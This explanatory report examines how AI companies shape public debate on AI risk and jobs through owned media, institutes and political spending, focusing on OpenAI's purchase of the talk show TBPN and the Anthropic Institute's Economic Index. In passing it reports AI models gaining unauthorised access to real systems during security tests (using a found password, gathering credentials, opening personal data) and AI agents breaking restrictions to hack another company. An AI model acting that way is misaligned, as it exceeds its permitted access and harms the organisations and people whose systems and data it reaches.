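# How AI companies use media and public forums to shape debate about AI risk and jobs

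## Who the AI companies are and how companies speak to the public

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, the trained programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People in the field call these companies AI labs, though they sell products like other software firms. During 2025 and 2026, the labs and their backers between them bought a talk show, opened a research institute, ran a forum, commissioned films, paid influencers and gave money to newsrooms. Each of these is a channel, meaning an outlet, institute, forum, grant programme or campaign through which a company reaches public debate. Much of what the public hears through these channels concerns the dangers of AI and its effect on jobs, two subjects on which the companies have a great deal to gain or lose.

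### Three companies and their stakes in 2026

OpenAI, run by Sam Altman, began in 2015 as a non-profit research group and became widely known when it released ChatGPT in late 2022. In June 2026 the company said it had filed confidential papers for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the general public. Its value at the time was $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that the company had made no final decision on timing. A confidential filing lets a company answer the regulator's questions before investors see the papers, so outsiders could not yet read OpenAI's list of risks.

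Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. It makes the Claude models and presents itself as the safety-minded lab. It is a public benefit corporation, which means it is legally obliged to balance its shareholders' interests against the responsible development of advanced AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Anthropic published its IPO filing on 26 October 2026 and began trading on 19 November. The IPO raised a record $81.3 billion, and for part of the first day the market valued the company at more than $2 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

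How badly the labs need such sums is debatable. Primack (2026) wrote in *Anthropic files for its IPO* that their revenue, though massive, is not keeping pace with their spending. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) was more positive about Anthropic's accounts, noting that the company had raised $141 billion, still held $131 billion of it, and took in more cash than it paid out in the first half of the year. But he put its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about six times the cash it held. Customers can also cut their use of Claude fairly quickly. A company in that position depends on steep growth for years, and therefore on what customers, investors and officials believe about AI.

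Google bought the London company DeepMind in 2014 and merged it with its own AI research group in 2023 to form Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models. Its parent, Alphabet, has traded on the stock market since 2004, so the lab had no share sale to prepare for. Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising, and it has a stake in protecting and extending that very large business and in how governments treat it. In 2024, a US court ruled that Google held an illegal monopoly in search. Google competes with Anthropic but also invests in it and supplies it with computing power, so their interests overlap.

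All of them faced a public uneasy about AI and the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, which decided the makeup of the Congress that might regulate them. A week before the vote, *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better* (Bonifacic, 2026) described Anthropic as "rightly worried about its regulatory future". The company's open disputes with Washington support that description. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists a court case over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk, an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission (the US consumer protection and competition agency) and the possible return of export controls. Anthropic also told investors that its deals with Google, Amazon, Microsoft and the chip company Broadcom could draw antitrust scrutiny.

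### Two disputes

One argument is about how dangerous advanced AI is and who should control it. In September 2026, Altman and Amodei both said that the best American models had become dangerous, that governments should regulate them, and that independent testers should examine them before release. Garance Burke of the Associated Press described the campaign in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). President Donald Trump called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for calls to slow down.

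The dispute has at least one more side. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, objected that the warnings focus too much on existential risk (the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects) and too little on harms already happening. Her example was military AI, which people already use to kill. Someone who holds this view can think the labs are dangerous and still distrust their warnings.

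People who agree about the dangers of AI may still disagree about how to control it. The US government already tests some models, which labs submit voluntarily, through a small agency called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The government could keep that arrangement, make testing compulsory, or leave it to private auditors, which OpenAI favours if the government will not regulate. Each option gives the labs a different amount of say over how their models are tested.

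The other argument is about how many jobs AI will eliminate and who should pay for the adjustment. In May 2025 Amodei predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. Other technology executives and many economists expect a slower change, in which AI takes over some tasks within a job and creates demand for others. Workers could pay for the adjustment through lost wages, or taxpayers could fund retraining and unemployment benefits. Governments could also tax AI companies to fund that support. Job forecasts therefore affect the debate over who pays, because a new tax is harder to justify if few jobs will disappear.

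### Why alarm and reassurance can both pay

AI labs have incentives both to play down the harm their products might do and to emphasize it. Tobacco and oil companies, by contrast, have mostly played down the harm from their products.

An AI lab can benefit from calling its models either safe or dangerous. If it calls them safe enough, it can hope for lighter rules, quicker sales and better relations with an administration that dislikes regulation. If it calls them dangerous, it also tells investors that they are powerful. It may then end up helping to write the rules, and rules that require expensive testing burden a small competitor more than a company with billions in the bank. Shoker added that Silicon Valley is more comfortable with talk of unproven future threats than with talk of surveillance, hacking incidents or the environmental harm from data centres.

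AI companies can also benefit from both alarming and reassuring claims about jobs. The prediction that AI will soon do the work of junior analysts frightens those analysts but appeals to their employers. Reassurance weakens the case for special taxes and makes employees less likely to resist the software their employer has just bought.

These incentives don't make the warnings insincere, but they do mean that whether a message is alarming or reassuring is poor evidence of whether a company means it. The warnings also have real drawbacks for the companies. Stanciuc reported that Anthropic told investors its public positions had drawn criticism from influential politicians, and that it might face investigations, selective enforcement, or worse treatment in government contracts and in visa decisions for its staff. Anthropic said it would keep speaking out anyway. It also points out that it was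 calling for regulation several years ago, long before it had shares to sell.

### Media and political money

Public relations professionals sort exposure by who controls it. Owned media are outlets a company controls, such as its website, podcast or research blog. Paid media are exposure it buys, such as a television advertisement or an influencer's sponsored post. Earned media are coverage that others choose to give the company.

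Anthropic's share sale illustrates the difference between owned and earned media. On 26 October, Anthropic (2026) posted a notice on its own website, an owned channel. The notice contains little beyond the stock exchange, the ticker symbol and the names of the banks, because US law restricts what a company may publish while it prepares to sell shares. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), published the same day, discussed extinction, blackmail by AI models and hundreds of billions of dollars in computing commitments. This was earned coverage, based on material Anthropic supplied but published under a headline it did not choose.

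The categories overlap in practice. A company can buy an outlet that built its reputation by covering that company, or give a grant to a newsroom that then reports on AI. Readers may see the resulting article as earned coverage, even though company money helped pay for it.

Besides using the media, AI companies have ways to influence officials and elections. Lobbying means contacting officials to influence their decisions, as when a lab's employee asks a senator's staff to soften a clause in a bill on model testing. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but it may not coordinate with candidates and must report its donors. The backers of one super PAC, Leading the Future, include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A 501(c)(4), named after a section of the US tax code, is a non-profit that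 may campaign on political issues and generally need not name its donors publicly. Anthropic has openly funded one called Public First Action.

These forms can combine, as when a 501(c)(4) gives money to a super PAC, whose report then lists the non-profit but not its donors. Media and political spending also support each other, since a lobbyist can persuade a senator more easily when the senator's voters already agree with the client.

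### Informing and positioning

Informing means giving the public what it needs to judge a question, even when doing so hurts the company. Positioning means improving how people see the company or how governments regulate it. Both terms describe what a communication does, whether or not it is true. A company can position itself using only accurate statements, by choosing which ones to make and when.

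The form Anthropic filed to sell shares, known as an S-1, must include a "risk factors" section on what could go wrong for investors. Anthropic's section runs to more than 90 pages. Mills counted almost 70,000 words, compared with fewer than 16,000 in the filing of Meta, the owner of Facebook. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its models' abilities might advance faster than its safety measures. It also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during security tests. In one incident, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed system settings and opened an individual's personal information.

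Mills judged the filing "an unusually candid warning". Mowshowitz read it closely and came to nearly the opposite view. He argued that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats controlling AI as a fairly ordinary engineering problem, and plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. He thought the company wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible.

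Both views can be right. The filing is startling compared with other companies' share-sale documents, but mild compared with what Anthropic's own leaders have said elsewhere about the stakes. Its length means little, because investors can sue a company that leaves a material risk out of its S-1. Lawyers therefore have good reason to include every risk they can think of, and a general sentence about catastrophe is easy to add. The account of the four models is more informative because it is specific and embarrassing, and it gives customers and regulators something to ask about. The tone of the surrounding text does a good deal to position the company.

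### Five questions to ask of a channel

A company's motives are hard to see from outside, and it may have several at once. It is easier to observe how a channel is set up. Five questions about that setup apply equally well to a talk show and a research institute, though no single answer is conclusive on its own.

1. Who owns or funds it? The answer identifies the people who can appoint the staff, cut the budget or shut the place down. It does not show that they use this power. Some owners promise editorial independence, the right of an outlet's staff to choose subjects, guests and conclusions without the owner's approval, and some keep the promise. A company that owns no part of an outlet may still have influence over it as a large advertiser.

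2. To whom does it report? The reporting line is the executive to whom a unit answers, and it shows what the company expects of that unit. A research group that answers to the head of communications probably has a communications job to do. But this is evidence about expectations only. Researchers can do honest work under a lobbyist, and researchers under a chief scientist can still learn which results will annoy the board.

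3. Does the audience know who pays? If it does, readers and viewers can allow for the interest behind the message, and the company at least accepts being associated with it. Disclosure does not make a claim accurate, however. Nor does concealment make it false, though it does raise the question of why the sponsor preferred to stay out of sight. The place of the disclosure matters too, since few people who watch a short video will go looking for a line on the sponsor's website.

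4. Has it published an adverse finding? This means a result or statement that harms the interests of the company that paid for it. It is better evidence of independence than any charter, because it shows the freedom in use. It can mislead in two ways. A company may release a small embarrassment to gain credit for honesty, and it may have had no choice: Anthropic disclosed its models' break-ins in a document where omissions carry legal risk. The absence of adverse findings is harder still to interpret. In a channel three months old it means very little. After years of steady output on a contested subject it begins to look like a policy.

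5. Can outsiders check what it says? A result that a rival can reproduce from published data stands, whoever paid for it, which makes this the most useful question for claims of fact. The answer can differ within a single document. Accountants can compare Anthropic's computing commitments with signed contracts. Its statement that it found no sign of the four models trying to evade oversight rests on what the company itself looked for and reported. Even good access has a limit, because a check on published work can catch an error in it but cannot reveal the study that the company decided not to publish.

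## OpenAI's purchase of the talk show TBPN

On 2 April 2026, OpenAI bought the Technology Business Programming Network, or TBPN, a daily online talk show with a small audience of company founders, investors and executives. The hosts constantly discuss AI, including OpenAI and its rivals. OpenAI promised to leave editorial decisions to the hosts. It also wanted their help with its marketing and placed them under its chief political strategist.

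### The show before the sale

John Coogan and Jordi Hays started TBPN in October 2024 as a weekly podcast recorded in a dark room at a Los Angeles club (Frankel, 2026, *Why Top Tech Titans Talk to TBPN*). Coogan had previously co-founded the meal-replacement company Soylent, and Hays the fundraising platform Party Round, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Acquires Tech Talk Show TBPN in Major Move Into Media*. Since March 2025 they have streamed live for three hours every weekday.

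The show looks and sounds like a sports broadcast. The hosts, Coogan and Hays, treat an executive's move between companies as a player transfer, with mock "breaking news" graphics. Their guests have included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Alex Karp of Palantir and Sam Altman. Gentle questioning helped attract them. Public relations teams across Silicon Valley soon came to see the livestream as a "safe space", according to Above Avalon's *Acquiring TBPN Is an OpenAI Hail Mary Pass*. Coogan and Hays told the New York Times in 2025 that they did not consider themselves journalists, a remark that Defector's *Tech Media Propaganda Operation Makes It Official, Goes In-House At OpenAI* later used against them.

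The show has about 70,000 regular daily viewers, according to Frankel. It had only 58,000 YouTube subscribers when OpenAI bought it, though it also streams elsewhere. Above Avalon reported that the show had 11 employees and that short clips from the livestream attract more attention than the livestream itself.

TBPN was profitable, had no outside investors and expected $5 million in advertising revenue in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN*. The same reporting gave a 2026 revenue goal of $15 million, but Shontell (2026), in *3 reasons OpenAI buying daily tech show TBPN for hundreds of millions*, put it at around $30 million.

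Coogan had known Altman for about 13 years when OpenAI bought the show. Altman invested in Coogan's first company in 2013 and helped it through a financing crisis, according to TBPN Digest's *OpenAI acquires TBPN in deal that preserves editorial independence* (2026), a summary of what the hosts told viewers that day. Coogan later worked at Founders Fund, a venture capital firm, where he watched OpenAI raise money after the release of ChatGPT. Altman was the first head of an AI lab to appear on the show. OpenAI was therefore buying from a friend of its chief executive, and the show's coverage was already friendly before the sale.

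### The price and the terms

Neither company disclosed the price. The Financial Times reported that it was in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars, and OpenAI declined to comment on the figure. By June, Frankel was citing a reported price of $100 million to $125 million. If that is right, OpenAI paid 20 to 25 times TBPN's 2025 revenue, or roughly $1,400 to $1,800 for each regular viewer. OpenAI could easily afford this, since it announced a $122 billion funding round, about a thousand times as much, in the same week as the deal.

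OpenAI intended to wind down the show's advertising business, so revenue does not explain the price. It paid for the audience and the people who had built it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buys Tech Talk Show TBPN in Rare Move Into Media* (2026) noted that OpenAI had made most of its earlier purchases to recruit talent from AI and related firms. Recruitment may have mattered here too. Shontell pointed out that OpenAI had been without a chief communications officer since Hannah Wong left earlier in the year. Its chief marketing officer, Kate Rouch, left in April, according to ZURB's *OpenAI lost four execs in weeks then signed IBM and Thrive*.

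Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's chief executive of applications, led the purchase while also overseeing the communications department. OpenAI had approached TBPN early in 2026. The news surprised OpenAI's staff, some of whom reportedly took it for an April Fools' joke.

### The announcement

OpenAI (2026) published the memo in which Simo told employees about the purchase. She wrote that TBPN would "run their programming, choose their guests, and make their own editorial decisions", and that OpenAI was explicitly protecting this editorial independence in the agreement.

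She made the promise because, she said, independence is "foundational to their credibility". That is a sensible commercial reason, but it is narrower than believing the public should have independent coverage of OpenAI. It gives OpenAI a reason to protect the hosts' freedom as long as their credibility helps the company more than what they might say would hurt it.

In the next paragraph, Simo praised the hosts' "comms and marketing instincts" and said she wanted to use their talent outside the show to help people understand what AI would do to their daily lives. The same people would therefore interview the industry's leaders for three hours a day and help OpenAI with its messaging the rest of the time. The memo does not mention any separation between the two jobs, such as a rule that keeps hosts from covering a product launch they advised on.

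Simo also wrote that OpenAI ought to give people somewhere to hold a "constructive conversation" about how AI is changing the world, and she wanted those who build and use the technology to be at the centre of it. Those groups are a reasonable choice for a technology show, but they are also the people most likely to be enthusiastic about AI. Her description leaves less room for a paralegal whose firm has stopped hiring, or a family suing over a chatbot's advice.

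Hays said in a statement that he and his colleagues had criticised the industry at times and had found OpenAI open to feedback. He described the sale as a move "from commentary to real impact" in how people around the world receive and understand the technology, but told viewers on X that TBPN would stay the same. It is hard to see how both claims could be wholly true unless the impact was to come entirely from the work outside the show.

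### Chris Lehane

Simo's memo put TBPN in OpenAI's strategy organisation, reporting to Chris Lehane. As chief global affairs officer, Lehane is responsible for the company's dealings with governments. Lapowsky's *The "guerilla warrior" who taught OpenAI to fight* draws on interviews with 18 people to describe Lehane's career. He worked in Bill Clinton's White House, where he coined the phrase "vast right-wing conspiracy" and tried to discredit the president's investigators. He later helped Airbnb resist local housing rules. He then set up Fairshake, a super PAC for the cryptocurrency industry that worked to defeat unfriendly candidates in 2024.

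Lehane advised Altman as a consultant in November 2023, when OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman as chief executive. He joined the company in early 2024 and had taken over its global policy work by August. His predecessor, Anna Makanju, had courted lawmakers while Altman was asking Congress to license companies like his own. Under Lehane, the company has fought state regulation harder. According to The Information, he also informally advises the super PAC Leading the Future.

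TBPN now reports to Lehane, who said in a talk at Amherst College that people who attack you should face consequences, at least by having their motives and backers exposed. OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told Lapowsky that he leads the policy team with the aim of making AI's disruption benefit people, and that he believes the company should be open about problems and offer solutions. A friend said that Lehane has to believe in a fight before he takes it on.

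The publication that ran Lapowsky's article, Transformer, also has financial ties to a group with a stake in the debate. The article discloses that Transformer's publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, has received money from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI.

The decision to have TBPN report to Lehane also drew criticism. Malik (2026), in *Why OpenAI bought TBPN*, argued that no company would put an independent outlet under its political operative, and concluded that OpenAI saw the show as part of its wider strategy. The timing may offer a more mundane explanation. The communications post was empty, and Simo, who was covering it, announced a planned medical leave the day after the sale. She needed to hand the show to a senior executive, and Lehane was one of the few with press experience.

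Even so, the choice suggests that OpenAI expected the show to help more with politics than with selling subscriptions. It could have put the show under its sales or product staff, but it chose Lehane, whose concern is politics. The public mood worries him, and he told Axios (2026) in May that bad politics could crush the AI companies if they failed to share the wealth they create. He told Gold and Stelter, in *OpenAI isn’t just buying a podcast — it’s buying influence*, that TBPN's hosts had "cracked the code" with an important audience and that OpenAI wanted them to explain the "how and the why" of AI to much larger ones.

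### What a guarantee can protect

Lehane says the contract guarantees TBPN's editorial independence. TBPN's president, Dylan Abruscato, has said the show keeps full control of its editorial decisions and branding. The companies have not disclosed the terms, so outsiders know of the guarantee only through statements from the parties to the contract.

A clause of this kind works best against acts that leave evidence. If an OpenAI executive emailed the hosts to cancel a guest who was suing the company, they could refuse and point to the contract. They could do the same if someone ordered them to drop a subject or rename the programme after an OpenAI product. The live format also helps, because nobody can cut an awkward answer before viewers hear it. Coogan relied on this when he told the audience that "we don't need to run anything through anyone".

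Enforcement is less certain because OpenAI now owns TBPN, so any dispute between them would be between a company and its own subsidiary. The founders may have personal rights under the agreement, but whether they do, how long those rights last and what happens to them if the founders leave all depend on the contract's terms. The promise is also made to the hosts, not the viewers. Coogan and Hays could decide to go easy on OpenAI without breaching the agreement, because that would be an editorial decision too.

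The guarantee therefore doesn't cover self-censorship, which requires no instruction and often no conscious choice. A host who spent the morning helping OpenAI's marketing staff with an announcement knows the people behind it and how hard they worked. That afternoon he may ask a softer question than he would have asked a year earlier, and believe it was the better question. The Decoder's *OpenAI decides the best way to fight critical AI coverage is to* argued that OpenAI can't promise both free reporting and integration into corporate communications, because it pays the salaries, sets the structure and can replace staff at any time. The article says TBPN answers to the communications department, which is not what Simo's memo says, but the objection still holds because of TBPN's marketing duties.

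A contract can let TBPN choose whom to invite, but it can't make anyone appear. Axios doubted that the show could still get interviews with OpenAI's competitors and thought it might come to feature mainly OpenAI's partners and investors. Executives at Google or Anthropic have to consider that an appearance now helps a rival's show build its audience. If they stay away, the show's range of guests will narrow even if OpenAI never interferes.

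Ending advertising removes TBPN's incentive to be polite to the technology companies that sponsored it, but it also leaves OpenAI as the show's only source of income. An independent TBPN that lost an advertiser over a harsh interview could look for another. The present TBPN has no second source of income ready, while most newsrooms that accept a grant from an AI company at least have subscribers or other donors. OpenAI could cut the show's budget for ordinary financial reasons without breaking any promise about guests and subjects.

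If TBPN controls its own branding, it also decides how prominently its clips name OpenAI as the owner. The press covered the sale widely, so regular viewers in the technology business probably know who owns the show, but someone who sees a 40-second clip on a phone may not.

### Arguments over the purchase

Lehane has argued that the show's independence serves OpenAI's interest. He told Semafor (*OpenAI’s talk show acquisition points to the industry’s image problem*, 2026) that the show will be more effective the more independent it is and the more people recognise that independence. Altman similarly said on X that he did not expect the hosts to go any easier on OpenAI and would probably supply them with "occasional stupid decisions" to discuss.

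The argument is partly right, because an audience of investors and engineers would notice if the jokes about OpenAI suddenly stopped, and many would leave. But it is weaker for large matters than for small ones. A self-interested owner would welcome teasing about a clumsy product launch, which does the company no harm and makes the show more credible. The same owner would dread a long interview, broadcast shortly before a share sale, with a former employee who accuses OpenAI of recklessness, because it could do the company serious harm.

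Lehane also weakened his own case by comparing the deal to sponsored articles in newspapers and to the channels that sports teams run. Fans enjoy a team's channel and sometimes learn a lot from it, but they don't expect it to investigate the team's owner.

Coogan and Hays defended the sale by stressing continuity. They told viewers that they had turned down exclusivity deals in the past and had sent scoops elsewhere, because the show exists to discuss news more than to break it. Coogan said that he was loyal to the American AI industry as a whole and had never regarded another investor's success as a loss for himself. This may well be sincere, and it answers the worry that TBPN will disparage OpenAI's competitors. But it does not help with disputes between the labs and their critics, such as who should test models or who should pay when jobs disappear, because loyalty to the industry means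 taking a side in them.

Martin Peers of The Information called the promise of independence irrelevant, saying nobody could imagine TBPN doing a hard-hitting piece on OpenAI. He did not hold that against the show, because technology people may reasonably want somewhere to talk to one another. Defector was harsher, asking, "What good is independence to a hype man?" In its view, the show had always been marketing, so nothing would have to change.

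If these critics are right about the old TBPN, the public did not lose a watchdog when OpenAI bought the show in April 2026, though it may have lost a place where the heads of competing companies all talked to the same two hosts and none of them owned the show. The plan to expand also matters more on this view. A friendly show for 70,000 insiders has little effect on what most people think about AI, but the same show with OpenAI's money might have some. Defector expected OpenAI to use it to spread optimism about AI to a sceptical public.

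Other sceptics doubted that the purchase would work even as marketing. Above Avalon gave it low odds of success and called it a sign that OpenAI was alarmed by Anthropic's recent successes. Semafor thought that turning a hub for the whole industry into one company's "influence arm" would drive off some guests and viewers. OpenAI had also closed its video app Sora the month before to concentrate on its main products. Lehane replied that the company was rationing computing power and that a talk show uses none.

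Shontell thought the deal made more sense than it first appeared. She argued that it gave OpenAI a way to distribute its messages and perhaps people to write them, and that live video will keep its value as viewers learn to distrust recordings that AI could have made. Her first two reasons are hard to reconcile with the guarantee, because they assume that OpenAI will use the show or its hosts to promote itself.

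### Earlier purchases by technology and finance companies

Gold and Stelter trace the pattern of companies owning media to 1926, when the radio manufacturer RCA created the broadcaster NBC partly to sell radios. Several technology and finance companies tried something similar in the five years before the TBPN deal, with varying results.

HubSpot, which sells marketing software, bought the business newsletter The Hustle in 2021 for about $27 million, according to the newsletter Memorandum. It has since added other outlets, and its YouTube channels have 2.9 million subscribers. In *OpenAI’s TBPN deal shows how talent, media, and influence are collapsing into*, Hunt (2026) credits this growth to leaving the editors alone. HubSpot earns its return by turning readers into software customers and does not depend on advertising. Hunt thinks relying on advertising would make it hard for a show as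 small as TBPN to stay independent. Hunt runs HubSpot's media division, so he is praising his own work. Still, the outlets have survived and grown for five years, which most corporate media ventures have not done.

Andreessen Horowitz first tried to build its own outlet, a publication called Future, which it launched in 2021 and closed 18 months later after readers and staff had left. In April 2025 it bought Turpentine, a podcast network that already had an audience, and made its founder, Erik Torenberg, a general partner. The firm seems to have concluded that buying an outlet people already trust is easier than building that trust itself. Simo used much the same reasoning when she wrote that OpenAI would rather support TBPN than try to recreate it.

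Plaid, which connects bank accounts to financial apps, bought the newsletter This Week in Fintech in March 2026, too recently for anyone to judge the result. Robinhood, the share-trading app, launched its own outlet, Sherwood, in 2023, so there is no purchase price or earlier readership to compare its results with. Axios also cited a failure, in which the gambling company Penn Entertainment bought Barstool Sports and later sold it back to its founder, Dave Portnoy.

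HubSpot has the best record of these companies, but its purchase is the least relevant to TBPN. The Hustle covers business in general, so its editors can go months without needing to mention marketing software, whereas Coogan and Hays have to discuss OpenAI every week. Plaid's purchase is a closer comparison, since a newsletter about financial technology must sometimes cover Plaid and its competitors. The stakes for the public are still smaller, because few voters have strong feelings about how an app connects to a bank.

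### Coverage of OpenAI since the sale

In the months after it bought TBPN, OpenAI made news that the show could discuss. Over the summer, hundreds of its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke their restrictions and hacked into another company without anyone telling them to, according to PBS News' *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation* (2026). In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers. They said it was punishing them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers, while OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

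In an interview that made news in early October, a Vanity Fair journalist asked Altman about a woman who had killed herself after using ChatGPT, and an OpenAI publicist told the journalist to move on. Altman still went on to discuss ChatGPT and mental health. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Publicist Tells Journalist to 'Move On' When Sam Altman Is Asked* (2026) made the interruption its headline. An outside interviewer can ask a question that the company dislikes and publish the company's attempt to stop it. On TBPN, such a question would come up only if the hosts chose to ask it.

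No systematic study has examined how TBPN covered these events, or how its treatment of OpenAI has changed since April. Individual episodes aren't enough to judge by, because someone choosing from 15 hours of talk a week could accurately quote either a sharp exchange or a fawning one. Simo, who made the public promise, stepped down on medical leave in the summer, which makes evidence of whether the promise is being kept more useful.

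Researchers could do such a study fairly cheaply because the episodes are public. They would transcribe every broadcast from March 2025 onwards, divide the transcripts into segments about particular companies, and replace company names and other obvious clues with neutral labels. Raters would then judge each segment as friendly, neutral or critical without knowing which company it concerns. The "before" period should end in December 2025, because OpenAI made its approach early in 2026 and hosts negotiating a sale may already be careful.

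The main measure would be the change in criticism of OpenAI minus the change in criticism of its rivals. In a hypothetical case, if critical segments about OpenAI fell from 20 per cent of the total to 12, while those about Anthropic, Google and Meta fell from 20 to 18, the drops would be eight points and two. A general change of mood on the show would not explain the six-point difference.

This measure misses any gain that all the companies share, because the subtraction cancels it out. Much of TBPN's value to OpenAI might come from optimism about AI in general, which would also benefit Anthropic and Google. The researchers would therefore need a second comparison, with a similar technology show that no AI company has bought. They should compare how the two shows discuss job losses and regulation, the subjects on which the labs' interests are most alike.

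The researchers would need a separate method for stories that TBPN skipped, since they can't rate segments the hosts never recorded. They could list important events from outside news coverage, then check how long TBPN spent on each, who appeared as a guest and whether the hosts mentioned their owner. The summer's incidents suit this method well because Anthropic and Meta had similar trouble with their own agents. The researchers would have to account for differences in severity, for instance by comparing TBPN's airtime for each company's incident with how much outside newsrooms covered it. The October firings are harder to use because they have no obvious counterpart at a rival.

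If criticism of OpenAI fell sharply after the sale, that would be strong evidence against the promise. No change would be harder to interpret. If the hosts hardly ever criticised OpenAI before the sale, they had little criticism to withdraw, and the figures would look the same whether or not the promise had any effect. Guest lists might be more informative. Researchers can count how many executives from rival companies appeared before and after April 2026, but only TBPN knows which others it invited.

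## The Anthropic Institute and its research on work

Anthropic launched the Anthropic Institute on 11 March 2026, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Launches Institute to Examine AI’s Impact on Jobs, Security, and Society*. The launch came three weeks before OpenAI bought TBPN and gave Anthropic a channel of its own, staffed by researchers. Anyone who reads the institute's work can see that it is part of Anthropic, but it is harder to tell how far its researchers can depart from the company's interests and how much of their work outsiders can check.

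### Staff and aims

The institute brought together three existing teams. The Frontier Red Team tests the limits of what Anthropic's models can do, Societal Impacts studies how people use AI, and Economic Research tracks AI's effect on jobs and the wider economy. The teams had about 30 people in total, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. Anthropic also announced new hires, including Anton Korinek, who took leave from his economics professorship at the University of Virginia to study how AI could reshape the economy. Zoë Hitzig, who had done similar research at OpenAI, joined to connect the economists' work with model training. The company was also hiring a small analytical staff, partly to "broadcast our work to the world".

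Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, leads the institute as Head of Public Benefit. He was a technology journalist and then OpenAI's policy director, and he writes an AI newsletter with more than 100,000 weekly readers, according to ITU's *Commissioner — Jack Clark*. He ran Anthropic's public policy team for more than five years before taking this job, The Verge reported. Anthropic did not say in its announcement whom he would report to. A co-founder can probably defend an awkward study better than a hired research director, but Clark spent years arguing the company's case to governments.

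Anthropic promised that the institute would report candidly on what the company learns from information that only the builders of advanced AI have. It also called the institute "a two-way street" and said that staff would engage with workers and industries facing displacement, and that what they heard would influence both the institute's research and how the whole company acts. The promise about the company's conduct is more demanding because keeping it would mean changing a product or a plan, while a research team can respond by running another survey.

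Anthropic launched the institute while it was suing 17 federal agencies and the Executive Office of the President over the Pentagon's supply-chain label. Clark told The Verge that the institute had been in the works for a while and that he had been considering such a role since November. The dispute probably didn't cause the launch, then, though it gave Anthropic good reason to welcome the attention. Clark also said he had no concerns about research funding.

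### The policy team

In the same announcement, Anthropic expanded its public policy team, which had tripled in size in 2025, and said it would open an office in Washington that spring. Sarah Heck, previously the head of external affairs, took over the team from Clark. Her staff work on subjects where the company has "defined priorities and perspectives", such as transparency rules, export controls and energy costs. In principle, they argue for positions the company already holds, while the institute investigates questions the company has not settled.

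In practice, the same people had worked on both sides of that division. Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) thanked Heck, Clark and Dario Amodei in the acknowledgements of *The Anthropic Economic Index Report*, published two months before the launch. The three may only have read a draft. But in 2025 Heck, the executive in charge of external affairs, also spoke to the press about the economists' results. Landymore reported in Futurism that when Bloomberg asked her whether the data supported Amodei's prediction about entry-level jobs, she gave a fair answer, "We don't know".

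Anthropic's research and policy work remained linked after the launch. The company published the institute's research agenda in May under the heading "Policy" on its website, and a company policy paper in June cited the economists' study of the labour market. Citing colleagues' research is normal and better than lobbying without evidence, but it gives the company an interest in the results.

The launch announcement contains no rule on who may see, delay or change a study before release. Publishing one would separate the two teams more firmly. The announcement also lacks a promise of editorial independence like the one OpenAI made to TBPN, although that promise has weaknesses. However, the institute's working paper on the economy in 2030 carries a note that the views are the authors' own and not necessarily Anthropic's.

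### How the Economic Index sorts conversations

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports, with a public dashboard, on what people do with Claude. It draws on conversations in the Claude apps and on traffic from businesses that connect their own software to the model. Each report up to March 2026 used a seven-day sample. Since June, the economists have sampled some conversations every day.

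Claude, rather than an employee, sorts the conversations by answering set questions about anonymised transcripts, as Anthropic (2026) explained in the January edition. The questions include whether the conversation was for work, personal life or coursework, how complex the task was, how much freedom the user gave Claude and whether Claude succeeded. The economists then match the task to the occupation whose workers typically do it, which lets them attach official wage figures to the conversation.

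They also label each conversation by how the user and Claude shared the work. They call it automation if the user hands over a task with little further input, as in "translate this document", and augmentation if the user works through the problem with Claude. The distinction matters to the jobs debate because automation looks more like replacing a worker, though a manager can automate an hour of her own work without replacing anyone.

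Suppose a café owner pastes in a supplier's contract and asks Claude how she could end it. Claude would probably label this as work, as automated, and as a task that belongs to a legal occupation. These labels are reasonable, but no lawyer was involved, and she might never have paid one. The index records the kind of task, and the economists acknowledge that they can't conclusively identify users' jobs.

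In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) reported that 93 per cent of conversations in its chat and office products produced an identifiable output. The most common outputs were explanations (17 per cent), documents and reports (15 per cent) and guidance (11 per cent). Personal use made up about 35 per cent of conversations on weekdays and just under half at weekends. Work linked to the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as much computing per conversation as work linked to the worst-paid third.

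For the June edition, the economists also surveyed about 9,700 users and linked their answers to their usage. Ten per cent thought it likely or very likely that they would lose their own job within a year. Respondents were more pessimistic about others, and more than a third put the chance of a junior colleague losing a job above 60 per cent. The users who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their own pay and job security.

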